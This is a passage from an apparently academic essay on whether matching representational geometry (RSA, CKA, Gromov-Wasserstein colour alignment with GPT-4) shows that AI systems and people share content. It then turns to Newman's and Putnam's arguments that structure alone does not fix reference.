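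Their other objection is that similar content is not enough for most of what we want from a theory of content, because two states with similar contents can be correct under different conditions. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but anyone who says a comatose man is dead is mistaken. An RSA score of 0.77, or even 0.95, would at best show that the person's and the model's contents are similar. The person could still be mistaken about the cup-shaped candle when the model is not.

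### Convergence between models, and how much of it is chance

Measures of this kind also underlie the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that AI models converge on one geometry. Huh and colleagues, who proposed it in 2024, compared vision models with language models by giving pictures to the vision models and accompanying texts to the language models. The more capable the language model was, the more its geometry resembled that of the vision models. This looked striking, since the language models had never received an image.

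Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of the trend could come from the size of the models. Two networks that produce unrelated random numbers should have a CKA score of zero, but their score is positive and grows with the number of units relative to the number of stimuli. This is because CKA in effect adds up the squared correlations between every unit in one network and every unit in the other, so accidental positive and negative correlations cannot cancel out. Depth can also raise the score, because researchers usually don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best result. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons and two with 48 layers each allow 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances of getting a high score by chance.

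To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues estimate how high a score chance alone would produce. They shuffle the texts, so that each picture is paired with an arbitrary text, and repeat the entire analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this many times, for example 200, and set the threshold at the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceed. Real scores below the threshold count as zero, and higher ones are rescaled to run from 0 at the threshold to 1 at the maximum. With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

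They then repeated the original comparison with 1,024 picture-text pairs and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. The correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For Procrustes distance, which measures the mismatch left after rotating one set of points onto the other, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. But for shared nearest neighbours, with ten neighbours per stimulus, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Chance agreement on that measure is only about 1 per cent here and does not depend on the number of units. Models that process video showed the same contrast.

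After the correction, the models' representations still match in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart close neighbours are, since a version of CKA that is sensitive only to small distances found no alignment. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, on which capable models converge on "who is near whom" and not on a common overall geometry. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, which implies it. They caution that finding little evidence of global convergence does not prove that there is none, and a correlation of 0.45 suggests that some of the trend may survive. The model families they tested, such as LLaMA and DINOv2, also date from 2023 or earlier.

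Shared neighbourhoods across text and images are still remarkable, and chance does not explain them. But the common human source of the data, which Ramidi and Scharp pointed to, could explain them. Shuffling the texts destroys every relation between a picture and its text, so we cannot tell from the corrected score why the two are related.

### Matching distances from different properties

Two systems can also have nearly the same geometry because they respond to different properties that happen to vary together. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) imagined two systems that compare points on a plane, one by the distance between them and the other by the angle between them as seen from the origin. They generated one cluster of points around (1, 8) and another around (8, 1). These clusters are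 far apart and lie in quite different directions from the origin, so the two systems' similarity tables correlated strongly. Clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8) are just as far apart but lie in the same direction, and the correlation was low. They call it a mimic effect when dissimilar systems get a high score, and a modulation effect when the score changes with the choice of stimuli.

They produced the same effects in VGG-16, the image classifier whose odd-one-out choices Mahner and colleagues compared with people's. One copy learned to sort ordinary small pictures into ten categories, and another learned from the same kind of pictures with one added pixel whose position indicated the category. They had chosen the ten positions so that the distances between them correlated at over 0.90 with the distances between categories in the ordinary network. The second network came to rely entirely on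 the pixel, classifying perfectly with it and near chance without it. On pictures with the pixel, its table of distances matched the ordinary network's about as well as the tables of two ordinary networks match each other. When other networks learned from pixels whose positions were unrelated to the ordinary distances, their tables matched the ordinary network's much less closely.

The same manipulation also worked with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region important for recognising objects. Dujmović and colleagues added a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels to the pictures that the monkeys had seen. A network that relied on the patch matched the geometry of the recordings as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. The monkeys had seen the pictures without the patch, so they cannot have relied on it as the network did.

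In both experiments the researchers had copied the target geometry into the positions of the pixels or patches, and one could object that natural images contain no such contrived match. A further experiment partly answers this objection. It used pictures of bodies, faces and inanimate objects, and the researchers placed the pixels without consulting any brain data. They put the pixels for animate things near each other and away from those for inanimate things, with faces closer to faces than to bodies. With this arrangement, the match to the geometry of the human inferior temporal cortex was as good as an ordinary network's, while random positions gave a worse match. Many properties of real photographs follow such a hierarchy. For example, dogs resemble cats more than ships in colour and texture as well as in shape.

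Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences from RSA are probable as well as possible. Their evidence that such mistakes are probable is weaker, because they placed every pixel themselves and acknowledge that they have not shown that such a property accounts for any published score. But their simulations do show that two systems can get a high score even when one is completely insensitive to the properties the other uses.

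The modulation effect makes it hard to maintain that the pixel network represented the same things as the ordinary one, even for someone who thinks that content consists entirely in relations between states. The two networks had a high score on pictures with the pixel and a low score on pictures without it, so on this view they would have the same contents on one test set and different contents on the other. A defender could reply that content depends on the relations among all the states a system could be in, but then a score from any particular set of pictures reflects only a sample of those relations.

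### Training on eight broad groups

Broad categories can strongly influence geometry even when the pictures are unaltered. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained networks to sort photographs into very few groups. To define the groups, they found the directions in which an existing network's activations varied most. Splitting the photographs in half along each of the three main directions gives eight groups. They then trained a new network to assign photographs to these groups, and another with the same design to learn the usual 1,000 categories from the same photographs.

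In RSA comparisons with brain scans of eight people and recordings from two macaques, networks trained on as few as eight broad groups matched the brain data as well as or better than networks trained on 1,000 categories. They did even better on the THINGS similarity judgements, where they surpassed every other model tested, including some trained on far more data. Networks trained on broad groups with about 1 per cent of the photographs still beat a 1,000-category network trained on all of them. Training on eight hand-made groups, defined by combinations of natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor, also gave a closer match to the judgements than training on 1,000 categories. But the choice of groups matters. When Mehta and Bonner defined the groups by raw pixel values, the networks matched the higher visual areas less well than an untrained network did.

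Mehta and Bonner take this to show that human-like representations can emerge from surprisingly simple goals. It may also show how much RSA scores depend on broad divisions. In the invented example with the cup, bowl, lamp and dog, a system that only separated the dog from the other three objects would score 0.88 against the brain, higher than the 0.77 of the network that distinguishes all four.

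The researchers checked whether a few categories were responsible for the advantage, and found that the network with eight groups came closer to human judgements for 82 per cent of the objects. For each object, however, they compared its dissimilarities to all the others. A network can get much of this right by putting animals with animals and food with food, without capturing how people see the differences between two animals. The researchers acknowledge that human vision also supports much finer recognition, which must require further learning. Training did not require these networks to tell apart objects in the same group, so the most human-like geometry in the comparison is weak evidence that a network sees a cup as a cup.

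### The same function with different distances

Distances between activations can also change while the network's output stays the same. In the toy layer with two units, the cup was at (1, 1), the bowl at (4, 1) and the lamp at (1, 5). Suppose we double the activity of the first unit and halve the strength of its outgoing connections. The next layer receives the same input, so the network's output cannot change. But the cup is now at (2, 1), the bowl at (8, 1) and the lamp at (2, 5). The distance from cup to bowl has grown from 3 to 6, while the distance from cup to lamp is still 4, so the cup's nearest neighbour is now the lamp instead of the bowl.

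Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed this freedom mathematically in simple two-layer networks and simulated more realistic ones. They found that two networks can be similar in function or in representation without being similar in both. Networks that tolerate random errors in their connections are an exception, since they have much less freedom and must use representations specific to the task. The toy layer suggests one reason, since doubling the first unit's activity also doubles the effect of any error in its outgoing connections. A match between two systems that both tolerate such errors may therefore be more informative than a match between arbitrary networks, because fewer geometries were available to them. It would still be evidence mainly about the task they perform.

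Geometry can also vary because of a symmetry in the stimuli. The directions on a circle have such a symmetry, since turning them all by the same angle gives the same set. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, consider four cells that respond to directions. Each cell has a preferred direction and does not respond to directions 90 degrees or more away from it. If the preferred directions are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, a stimulus at any of these angles activates only one cell, so the four patterns share no active cells. If we turn all the preferred directions by 45 degrees, each of the same stimuli activates two cells at a strength of 0.71, and stimuli 90 degrees apart share one of them. The similarity between such stimuli, calculated by multiplying their patterns cell by cell and adding the products, rises from 0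 to 0.5. In both cases a later stage can recover the direction perfectly.

They found the same thing in 1,000 small networks that had learned to reproduce a handwritten Japanese character at 180 different rotations. The preferred angles differed between networks by chance. The more two networks' preferred angles differed, the lower their CKA score was, with a correlation of −0.91, but the angles had no clear relation to how well a network reproduced the pictures. A researcher with only the scores might have concluded that the networks were doing different things.

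This matters less if many cells with broad preferences cover the circle, because the variation is then small. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also point out that the networks are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike. Recognising objects is probably not such a task, since objects such as cups usually stand upright. They found that rotating the images also changes the geometry in three standard vision models, but they do not claim that this variation leaves what those models do unchanged. We don't know how large the problem is in ordinary vision models, but a low score is weak evidence that two systems differ in function.

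### What would make a match strong evidence

Well-chosen stimuli can rule out some rival explanations of a match. Suppose one system responds only to the shape of crockery and another only to whether it is glazed. For two glazed cups and two unglazed bowls, both systems produce the same table of dissimilarities, so their tables correlate at 1. For a glazed cup, an unglazed cup, a glazed bowl and an unglazed bowl, their tables correlate at −0.5. If the tables of a person and a network correlate highly on the second set, the explanation cannot be that one uses only shape and the other only glaze. Dujmović and colleagues recommend controlled experiments of this kind, along with more varied sets of pictures and pictures chosen because rival models make conflicting predictions about them.

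Natural photographs have too many properties for researchers to separate them all, but comparing distances within a category keeps the broad categories from dominating the score. In the example with four stimuli, leaving out the dog lowers the score from 0.77 to 0.5.

The shuffled baseline helps to exclude chance, as long as the shuffling covers every choice the researchers made. They can also choose the layer using one set of stimuli and calculate the score on another, as Mehta and Bonner did. An untrained network is another useful comparison. In Mehta and Bonner's tests, a network with random connections matched the macaques' primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, better than any other model. Because this network had learned nothing, the match must come largely from its design and from the pictures themselves.

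None of these precautions shows that a system uses the distances researchers measure. To test this, researchers would have to change the activations, for example by moving the cup's pattern towards the bowl's, and see whether the network begins to confuse the two. If it does, and the geometry also matches a person's on crossed stimuli and within categories, the match is hard to explain unless both systems track at least some of the same visible properties.

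Even then, the researcher has supplied part of the match. RSA can compare the network's distance from cup to bowl with the person's because the researcher knows which photograph produced which pattern. This pairing connects each point to something in the world before the structures are compared. If structure alone determined what the states are about, it should be possible to recover the pairing from the distances. Methods based on optimal transport attempt this.

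## Matching without labels: colour spaces, symmetry and the inverted spectrum

Representational similarity analysis pairs states by the stimulus that produced them, which assumes too much for some questions. Suppose two people both call tomatoes red and grass green, but tomatoes look to one of them the way grass looks to the other. If a researcher pairs their tomato states because a tomato caused both, she rules out in advance the difference she wants to detect.

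She could also remove the labels from both tables of distances and look for the pairing that makes the tables agree best. In the toy layer, the distances were 3 from cup to bowl, 4 from cup to lamp and 5 from bowl to lamp. Suppose a second system has three states, X, Y and Z, and we don't know which object produced which state. The distances are 3 from X to Y, 4 from X to Z and 5 from Y to Z. For each of the six possible pairings, we can subtract each distance in the second system from its counterpart in the first, square the differences and add them up. Pairing cup with X, bowl with Y and lamp with Z gives 0. Swapping the partners of bowl and lamp means comparing 3 with 4 and 4 with 3, which gives 2. The other four pairings give 2, 6, 6 and 8, so we can find the best pairing from the distances alone.

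Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport extends this idea to large sets of items. It looks for the assignment Γ that minimises the following sum over all i, j, k and l:

GWD = min over Γ of Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Here Dᵢⱼ is the distance between items i and j in one system, D′ₖₗ is the distance between items k and l in the other, and Γᵢₖ is the share of item i that goes to item k. The sum adds up the squared differences between Dᵢⱼ and D′ₖₗ over all combinations of items, giving each more weight the more strongly the assignment links i to k and j to l. Every item has the same total weight, and all of it must be assigned, so the method cannot lower the sum by leaving out items that are hard to match or by sending everything to one point.

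With 93 items there are about 10¹⁴⁴ one-to-one pairings, far too many to try, so a program starts from a random assignment and improves it in small steps. It may get stuck at an assignment that no small change improves, although a very different one would be better. Researchers therefore run it many times and keep the result with the smallest sum. They use the labels only at the end, to count how many items have the right partner.

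### Ninety-three colours

In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) used this method to compare people with language models. They used ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision ("colour-neurotypical") and 257 with red-green colour blindness ("colour-atypical"). Each participant saw pairs drawn from 93 colours and rated how different they looked, from 0 to 7. No participant rated more than 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, so the researchers averaged the ratings within each group.

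GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs on the same scale, but were given only each colour's hex code, the six characters web designers use to specify amounts of red, green and blue. The researchers averaged five complete sets of ratings from each model. They also calculated distances in two standard colour spaces. RGB uses the amounts of red, green and blue directly, while LAB comes with a formula meant to approximate how different two colours look.

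| Compared with colour-neurotypical people | Correlation, using labels | Colours paired correctly, without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 of 93 (91.4%) |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4 of 93 (4.3%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 of 93 (11.8%) |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5 of 93 (5.4%) |
| Colour-atypical people | 0.57 | 7 of 93 (7.5%) |

Guessing would match one colour correctly on average. Without labels, LAB does hardly better than that, although its correlation with people is nearly as high as GPT-4's. A high correlation can come from the broad arrangement of the colours, but finding each colour's partner also depends on small differences between neighbours. The difference in matching also shows that GPT-4 was not just computing RGB or LAB distances from the codes. GPT-3.5's low score understates how well it did, because most of its colours were matched to similar ones and the score counts a match with a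 neighbouring shade as a complete failure.

In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) compared people with other people. They drew two separate groups of 128 colour-neurotypical participants, matched the groups' colours without labels, and repeated this 20 times with new groups. On average, the method matched 51 per cent of the colours correctly, and for 94 per cent the correct match was among the five strongest candidates. Groups of colour-atypical people matched each other about as well, at 57 per cent. But when one group was colour-neurotypical and the other colour-atypical, the rate was only 3.8 per cent, probably because reddish and greenish colours lie close together in the colour-atypical structure.

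The comparison with GPT-4 used all 426 participants, who gave up to 16 ratings per pair of colours on average, while a group of 128 gave fewer than five. The two studies also converted ratings into distances differently. Their results therefore don't show that GPT-4 agrees with people better than people agree with each other.

The match with GPT-4 is still striking, but it is only between ratings. Kawakita and colleagues had no access to the model's activations, and they say it remains unclear whether GPT-4 represents colours internally as people do. The prompt also said that people had described the colours, which may have led the model to predict human ratings. The participants came from an English-speaking region and the model probably learned mostly from English text, so both sets of ratings may draw on what English speakers write about colour. A version of GPT-4 that accepts images gave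 similar results when shown colour patches, with a slightly lower matching rate. These versions of GPT are several generations old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current models.

The task matters too. GPT-3.5 came slightly closer to colour-neurotypical people's ratings than colour-atypical people did. But a Stanford news item (2025) reports that colour-blind people and people with normal vision shared more colour associations with each other than with GPT-3.5.

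### Pictures and words

GPT-4 may have learned much of the structure of colour from descriptions of colour. Matching a vision model that has never received text with a language model that has never received an image would be a harder test. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, came close to this with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels or captions. For each class, such as cats, they averaged DINOv2's activations over many photographs and a language model's activations over several phrases. This gave each class one point in each system, and they tried to pair the points using only the distances between points within each system.

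With ten classes there are 3,628,800 possible pairings, few enough for a computer to check them all. The best match between DINOv2 and a language model was 80 per cent correct on the CIFAR-10 set of photographs and 100 per cent on the CINIC-10 set. Most of the 32 vision models tested did better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

These results reflect more than broad categories. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals and four are vehicles. If the distances only separated animals from vehicles, matching within each group would be random, and on average one animal and one vehicle would be paired correctly, or 20 per cent overall. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is rather unstable, though. In one comparison between DINOv2 and a language model, it averaged about 70 per cent, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points.

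For larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues drew classes from two collections of 100. They found sets of fewer than 40 classes that they could match accurately, but accuracy fell as the sets grew. The matching itself was blind, but they had chosen these sets with a formula that uses the correct pairing to find classes whose distances agree. The results therefore show that such sets exist, not that an arbitrary set would match. CLIP, a vision model trained on captioned images, did best on most of the larger problems. Its success is weaker evidence of independent convergence, because its training data already paired words with pictures.

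In another test, a program sorted the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten clusters by their DINOv2 activations. The researchers matched the clusters with ten words, and each photograph was given its cluster's word. At best, 51 per cent of the photographs received the right word. This is much worse than an ordinary classifier, but the system had no labels for individual photographs. The researchers did supply the ten words, however, and so assumed that there were ten categories to find.

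Failures to match are harder to interpret, because the search may have missed the best pairing. Schnaus and colleagues tested several search methods on a ten-class problem whose best pairing was entirely correct. An optimal-transport program like the one used for the colours never found that pairing, and on average only about a third of its pairs were correct. Kawakita and colleagues reduced this risk by running their program 500 times per comparison, but LAB's low score, for example, could still partly reflect a poor search. Computing the sum for the correct pairing would test this. If it is smaller than the sum the program found, the search has failed and the structures may match after all.

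Some of the structure that pictures share with words is there before a vision model has learned anything. Schnaus and colleagues started with correctly paired images and texts and shuffled a growing share of them, and the agreement between image distances and text distances steadily fell. The same happened when they replaced the trained vision model with an untrained one or with raw pixel values, although agreement was lower for the untrained network than for trained ones. They suggest this is because photographs of related things have similar colours, as with the green landscapes behind farm animals.

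### Symmetry

Blind matching can also fail because several pairings fit the distances equally well. Suppose a system's states for red, yellow, green and blue lie, in that order, at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. Neighbouring colours are then 1 apart and opposite colours √2 apart. Of the 24 ways to pair the four states with themselves, 8 keep every distance the same. Red can go to any of the four corners, green must then go to the opposite corner to stay √2 away, and yellow and blue can take the remaining two corners either way round. These 8 pairings correspond to the square's four rotations, including the one that leaves it in place, and its four reflections. Each is a symmetry of the structure, a rearrangement of its items that leaves all the relations unchanged.

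Now suppose that all six distances are different: 2.8 between yellow and green, 3.6 between yellow and red, 5 between red and green, 5.4 between green and blue, 5.8 between red and blue, and 7 between yellow and blue. Only yellow and green are 2.8 apart, so a pairing that preserves the distances must match those two with yellow and green, in some order. Only yellow and red are 3.6 apart, so it must match them with yellow and red. Yellow is in both pairs, so it must be matched with itself, and therefore so must green and red. Only blue is left, so the pairing matches every colour with itself.

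A few known pairs can remove a symmetry. In the square, fixing red leaves two possible pairings, one of which swaps yellow and blue, and fixing yellow as well leaves only one. Ramidi and Scharp describe work by Aho and colleagues that simulated word learning this way. The program had to match two new words with two new images by comparing them with words and images it could already pair. It was right about 80 per cent of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90 per cent with 83, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But a known pair, like a label, is information from outside the two structures.

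Because ratings are noisy, a nearly symmetrical structure causes almost as much trouble as a perfectly symmetrical one. In the example with six different distances, swapping red and green gives a sum of squared differences of only 1.6, while swapping yellow and blue gives about 23. Modest rating errors could make the red-green swap look like the best match, so it matters how much worse the next-best pairing is than the best one.

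### What a unique pairing gives us

A unique pairing lets us translate one table into the other. If someone replaced the colour names in GPT-4's table with code numbers, a researcher could use the human table to work out which colour each number stands for, and she would get most of them right. This is more than an ordinary correlation provides. But she can name the colours only because she already knows what the rows of the human table stand for. If both tables had code numbers, she could still match row 17 with row 52, but she would not know that either had anything to do with colour.

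A unique match doesn't supply content either, since the toy layer's cup, bowl and lamp also match the three villages in only one way. Three distances are easy to match by accident, but the 93 colours have 4,278 distances between them, which is a good reason to think that something connects GPT-4's ratings with human colour vision. That connection may come through the writings of people who see colours, and we need a theory of content to determine whether it makes the model's states represent colours, words for colours or neither.

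A match is also equally good in both directions, while representation usually goes only one way. Lyre (2022), in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, gives the example of his passport picture, which represents him although he does not represent it. Twins can resemble each other in every detail without either representing the other. Representation must therefore require something besides a match.

### The inverted spectrum

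The case of the tomato and the grass is a version of the inverted spectrum, a thought experiment that goes back to John Locke. In Allen's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the thought experiment involves two people whose colour experiences differ systematically, although both call tomatoes red and grass green. It raises the question of whether anyone could detect the difference.

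If human colour experience had the structure of the square, red and green could swap places without affecting anyone's similarity judgements. In 1999 the psychologist Stephen Palmer called the general limit the isomorphism constraint. Behaviour can reveal the relations among a person's colour experiences, but it cannot distinguish between two sets of experiences with the same relations. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019) makes the similar point that two subjects can give the same label to what they experience when they see a certain mixture of light, even if one is having the experience that the other has only with a completely different mixture.

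A common reply is that human colour space is too lopsided for an inversion to go unnoticed. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) describes the space as an asymmetric cone, with the hues arranged in a circle. Vivid yellow is much lighter than vivid blue. Someone who saw these two colours swapped would see lemons as dark and might judge lemon yellow to be closer to black than to white. Her similarity judgements would reveal the inversion, even if she had learned to call lemons yellow.

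The blind matches between groups of people support this reply. If some inversion of colour space preserved the distances nearly perfectly, the program should sometimes have found it and matched most colours with distant ones. But the matching rate was well above chance in all 20 comparisons between colour-neurotypical groups, and the right partner was usually among the top few candidates. So the typical structure does not seem to have such a symmetry. However, an average over 128 people could hide a few whose experiences are inverted. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that comparing individuals would take more than 4,000 judgements from each participant. They also acknowledge that similarity judgements may reflect what people know about colours as well as how colours look. A woman who has always heard yellow described as a light colour might rate it as one however it looks to her.

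Lopsidedness also doesn't rule out the possibility that someone's colour experiences have qualities the rest of us have never experienced, arranged in the same lopsided way. Their similarity judgements would all match ours, and no rearrangement of our own colours would describe the difference. This is why Kawakita and colleagues treat a structural match as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. Thomas Nagel allowed for something similar in his 1974 essay on what it is like to be a bat, where he remarked that structural features of perception might be easier to describe objectively, but that such a description would leave something out.

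### Experience as a place in a structure

Lyre denies that structure leaves anything out. On his view, neurophenomenal structuralism, an experience's place in the structure of possible experiences distinguishes it from all others. Orange, for instance, is the experience between yellow and red. He also claims that the structure of experience mirrors a structure in the brain. If he is right, two people could not have entirely different qualities in exactly the same arrangement, because qualities in the same places would be the same qualities.

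Lyre illustrates the idea with triangles. In an equilateral triangle, we cannot tell the corners apart by their distances from each other. If the sides are 3, 4 and 5 metres long, each corner has its own pair of distances to the others, so the structure alone identifies it. The asymmetry of colour space therefore matters to the structuralist too. If red and green were interchangeable like the corners of a square, their places in it would not explain why they look different.

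Lyre bases part of his case on how nervous systems work. Sensory cells respond to changes, and he argues that they pass on relations to the brain, such as differences in the rate and timing of signals, but not the intrinsic nature of the light or pressure that caused those signals. This is a reasonable description of how information about the world enters the brain, but somebody who believes that experiences have intrinsic qualities can accept all of it and say that those qualities belong to the brain's response, so they did not need to arrive from outside. Lyre's reply relies partly on physicalism, the view that everything mental is physical. He acknowledges that his only argument for a strictly necessary link between experience and the brain is that it fits a physicalist outlook.

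On this view, an experience depends on its relations to all the others, so a change anywhere in the structure affects every experience in it. Reds and greens are more alike for colour-atypical people than for others, so strictly speaking their experience of blue would be different too. No two people's similarity judgements agree exactly, so it may even follow that no two people ever have the same experience of any colour, which many will find hard to accept. A structuralist can say that experiences in similar places are similar, which seems sensible. But the structuralist then needs a way to measure similarity between places in different structures, and must say how similar two places have to be for two people to see the same red.

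*Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) also treats experience as a structure, but its view differs from Lyre's. It defends integrated information theory, which identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects in its physical substrate. On this theory, how an experience feels depends only on the experience itself, not on its relations to anything else. A match between tables of ratings would then be very weak evidence that two systems have the same experience, because systems with quite different physical causes and effects can produce the same ratings.

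Suppose, however, that Lyre is right and that GPT-4's colour structure is exactly the same as ours. It still wouldn't follow that GPT-4 experiences red as we do, because Lyre's theory is about which experience a conscious state is, not whether a state is conscious at all. For him, to see red is to be in a certain place in the structure of colour experiences and also to be subject to whatever general mechanism makes states conscious. He leaves that mechanism open and names several theories of consciousness that would fit. A structuralist therefore needs a further premise, that the language model has such a mechanism and that it acts on the states in question. The match would then be a reason to think that the model's red is like ours, but without that premise there may be no experience for the structure to identify. Kawakita and colleagues likewise decline to attribute experiences to language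 models on the basis of the match, and Allen agrees that the match doesn't imply any.

Calling the model's structure a structure of experiences would assume what we are trying to find out. The 93 colours have places in a structure of experience because people compared how they looked. GPT-4's table contains the same kind of numbers, but so would a spreadsheet of copied human averages, which would match people perfectly even though nobody thinks it sees red. What we can learn from a table of relations depends on which relations it records and what things they relate. The mathematician Max Newman based an objection to Bertrand Russell on this point in 1928.

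## Formal arguments that structure alone does not fix content

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell argued that our perceptions can teach us the structure of the physical world but not its intrinsic qualities. If we hear three notes of different pitch, he thought, we may assume that their causes differ in some respect that corresponds to pitch and form a series in that respect, but we cannot know what the causes are like in themselves. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, found this division of knowledge attractive, but he objected that if we know only the world's structure, we know almost nothing about it. The objection also bears on machine perception, because anyone who thinks a structural match alone gives two systems the same content assumes that a pattern of relations can determine what its items are about.

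### Newman's construction

Newman counts two systems as having the same structure when their members can be paired one-to-one so that two members of one system are related exactly when their partners in the other are. His example is a group of people and a sheet of paper with a dot for each person and a line joining the dots of any two who know each other. The group and the drawing have the same structure, though people are nothing like dots and knowing someone is nothing like being joined by a line.

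Russell's three notes are low, middle and high, and the relation "lower than" holds from low to middle, from low to high and from middle to high. Any other three things, such as a teaspoon, the Moon and a goldfish, can be paired with the notes in that order. We can then define a relation R that holds only from the teaspoon to the Moon, from the teaspoon to the goldfish and from the Moon to the goldfish. The three objects, related by R, have exactly the same structure as the notes, and we can know this without examining the objects.

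The general proof has the same steps. Let W be any structure, with a relation S among its items, and let A be any collection with as many members as W has items. Choose any one-to-one pairing f of the members of A with the items of W, and define R by the rule

R(a, b) holds if and only if S(f(a), f(b)) holds.

Then A has the structure W with respect to R, because we defined R to make it so. If A has too many members, we can ignore the extra ones. The proof relies on Russell's own broad definition of a relation, which allows any condition that picks out pairs of things, even a list of the pairs.

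If we know only that some relation with structure W holds among a set of things, we learn nothing about them except that there are enough of them. Three objects form nine ordered pairs, counting each object's pair with itself, so there are 2⁹ = 512 different relations on them. Six of these put the objects in a series. Others arrange them in a circle, or link one object to the other two. Any three things therefore form a series under one relation and a circle under another. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains that if we could know only the structure of the external world, the number of things in it would be the only fact left for observation to discover.

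A statement about structure can still be non-trivial if it specifies the relation. For example, "The causes of the three notes form a series in order of their frequency of vibration" does so, and it could be false. Newman says that the important statements about structure concern the structure produced by "a given, definite, relation". But to specify a relation, we must know something about it besides its structure. Newman concluded that Russell would have to accept that we know directly what it is for two unperceived events to be causally next to each other, and he suspected from parts of the book that Russell really held this view. A critic can then ask why we should not know other things about the world directly too.

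### Cats and cherries

Hilary Putnam used the same construction to ask what makes words refer to one thing rather than another. Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, imagines an ideal theory that is consistent and fits every observation anyone could make. Because the theory is consistent, all its sentences are true of some collection of items, perhaps purely mathematical ones. If the collection has as many items as the world has parts, we can pair the items with the parts and define the relations through the pairing, as Newman did. The theory is then true of the world under that interpretation of its words. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, credits Newman with anticipating the argument. He also points out that it needs no advanced logic, and that a world can satisfy any consistent theory if it has enough things in it.

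We can rearrange what words refer to without changing which sentences are true. Suppose a world contains only a cat, a mat, a cherry and a tree. The cat is on the mat, and the cherry is beside the tree. Let "cat" and "cherry" swap references, and let "mat" and "tree" do the same. "On" used to relate the cat to the mat, so let it relate the cherry to the tree instead. "The cat is on the mat" is still true, because the cherry has this new relation to the tree. "The cherry is on the tree" is still false, because the cat does not have the new relation to the mat. Every other sentence also keeps its truth value, because we have replaced each thing with its partner in the reference of every word. Adding more sentences to the language would not fix what the words refer to, because the rearrangement would cover those sentences too.

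One could object that the two interpretations agree only in the actual circumstances. If the cat walked away, "the cat is on the mat" would become false on the ordinary interpretation but stay true on the other, because the cherry would still be beside the tree. *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* (Abbott and Hauser, 1995) describes a more elaborate example that Putnam gave in a 1981 book to answer this objection. In his example, what "cat" and "mat" refer to depends on the circumstances. If a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words have their ordinary reference. If no cat is on a mat, the words refer to two kinds of things, the first of which are never on the second. "A cat is on a mat" is then true in exactly the same circumstances as before, and "on" keeps its ordinary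 meaning. Putnam also proved formally that one can construct such examples in general.

Everyday language has milder cases of this problem. Abbott and Hauser point out that "Kim is taller than Sally" and "Sally is shorter than Kim" are true in the same circumstances, although their words mean different things. So knowing when a whole sentence is true is not enough to know what its parts mean. In everyday cases we can work out the meanings from other sentences, but Putnam's rearrangement applies to all sentences at once.

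Putnam did not conclude that "cat" might really mean cherries. He thought the result absurd and blamed it on metaphysical realism, the view that the world is independent of our theories in such a way that even an ideal theory could be false. Lewis found it just as absurd, but he kept the realism. He concluded that something must constrain what our words refer to, apart from the requirement that what we say should be true.

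### The same rearrangement in a network

The argument also applies to the toy layer, where the cup is at (1, 1), the bowl at (4, 1) and the lamp at (1, 5). Suppose that each state represents the object that produces it, and a smaller distance between states represents a greater likeness between objects. The distance is 3 from cup to bowl and 5 from lamp to bowl, so the layer correctly represents the cup as more like the bowl than the lamp is.

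Now let (1, 1) represent the lamp and (1, 5) the cup. If distance still represented likeness, the layer would wrongly represent the lamp as more like the bowl than the cup is. But we can also reinterpret distance as representing likeness*. The lamp and the bowl are alike* to the degree that the cup and the bowl are alike, and the cup and the bowl are alike* to the degree that the lamp and the bowl are alike. The layer is then right and wrong in the same cases as before. We can reinterpret the output labels in the same way, so that "cup" refers to lamps.

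No activation, distance or output has changed. A complete description of the relations among the network's states would not be enough to work out whether (1, 1) is about cups or lamps. The triangle's lack of symmetry does not help, because it only gives each corner a unique partner in another triangle of the same shape. Finding a person whose states form such a triangle would not help either, because we could reassign what her states are about in the same way, and she and the network would match as well as before.

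### Whether only natural relations count

Likeness* looks contrived, as does the relation between the teaspoon, the Moon and the goldfish. Newman considered the reply that we should exclude "fictitious" relations, which only list the things they hold between. He answered that one can usually find a description to replace the list. For example, if we have named four events a, α, β and γ, the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" links the first to each of the others without listing them. One could insist that the relation be important as well as real, but someone who knows only which things a relation links cannot judge its importance.

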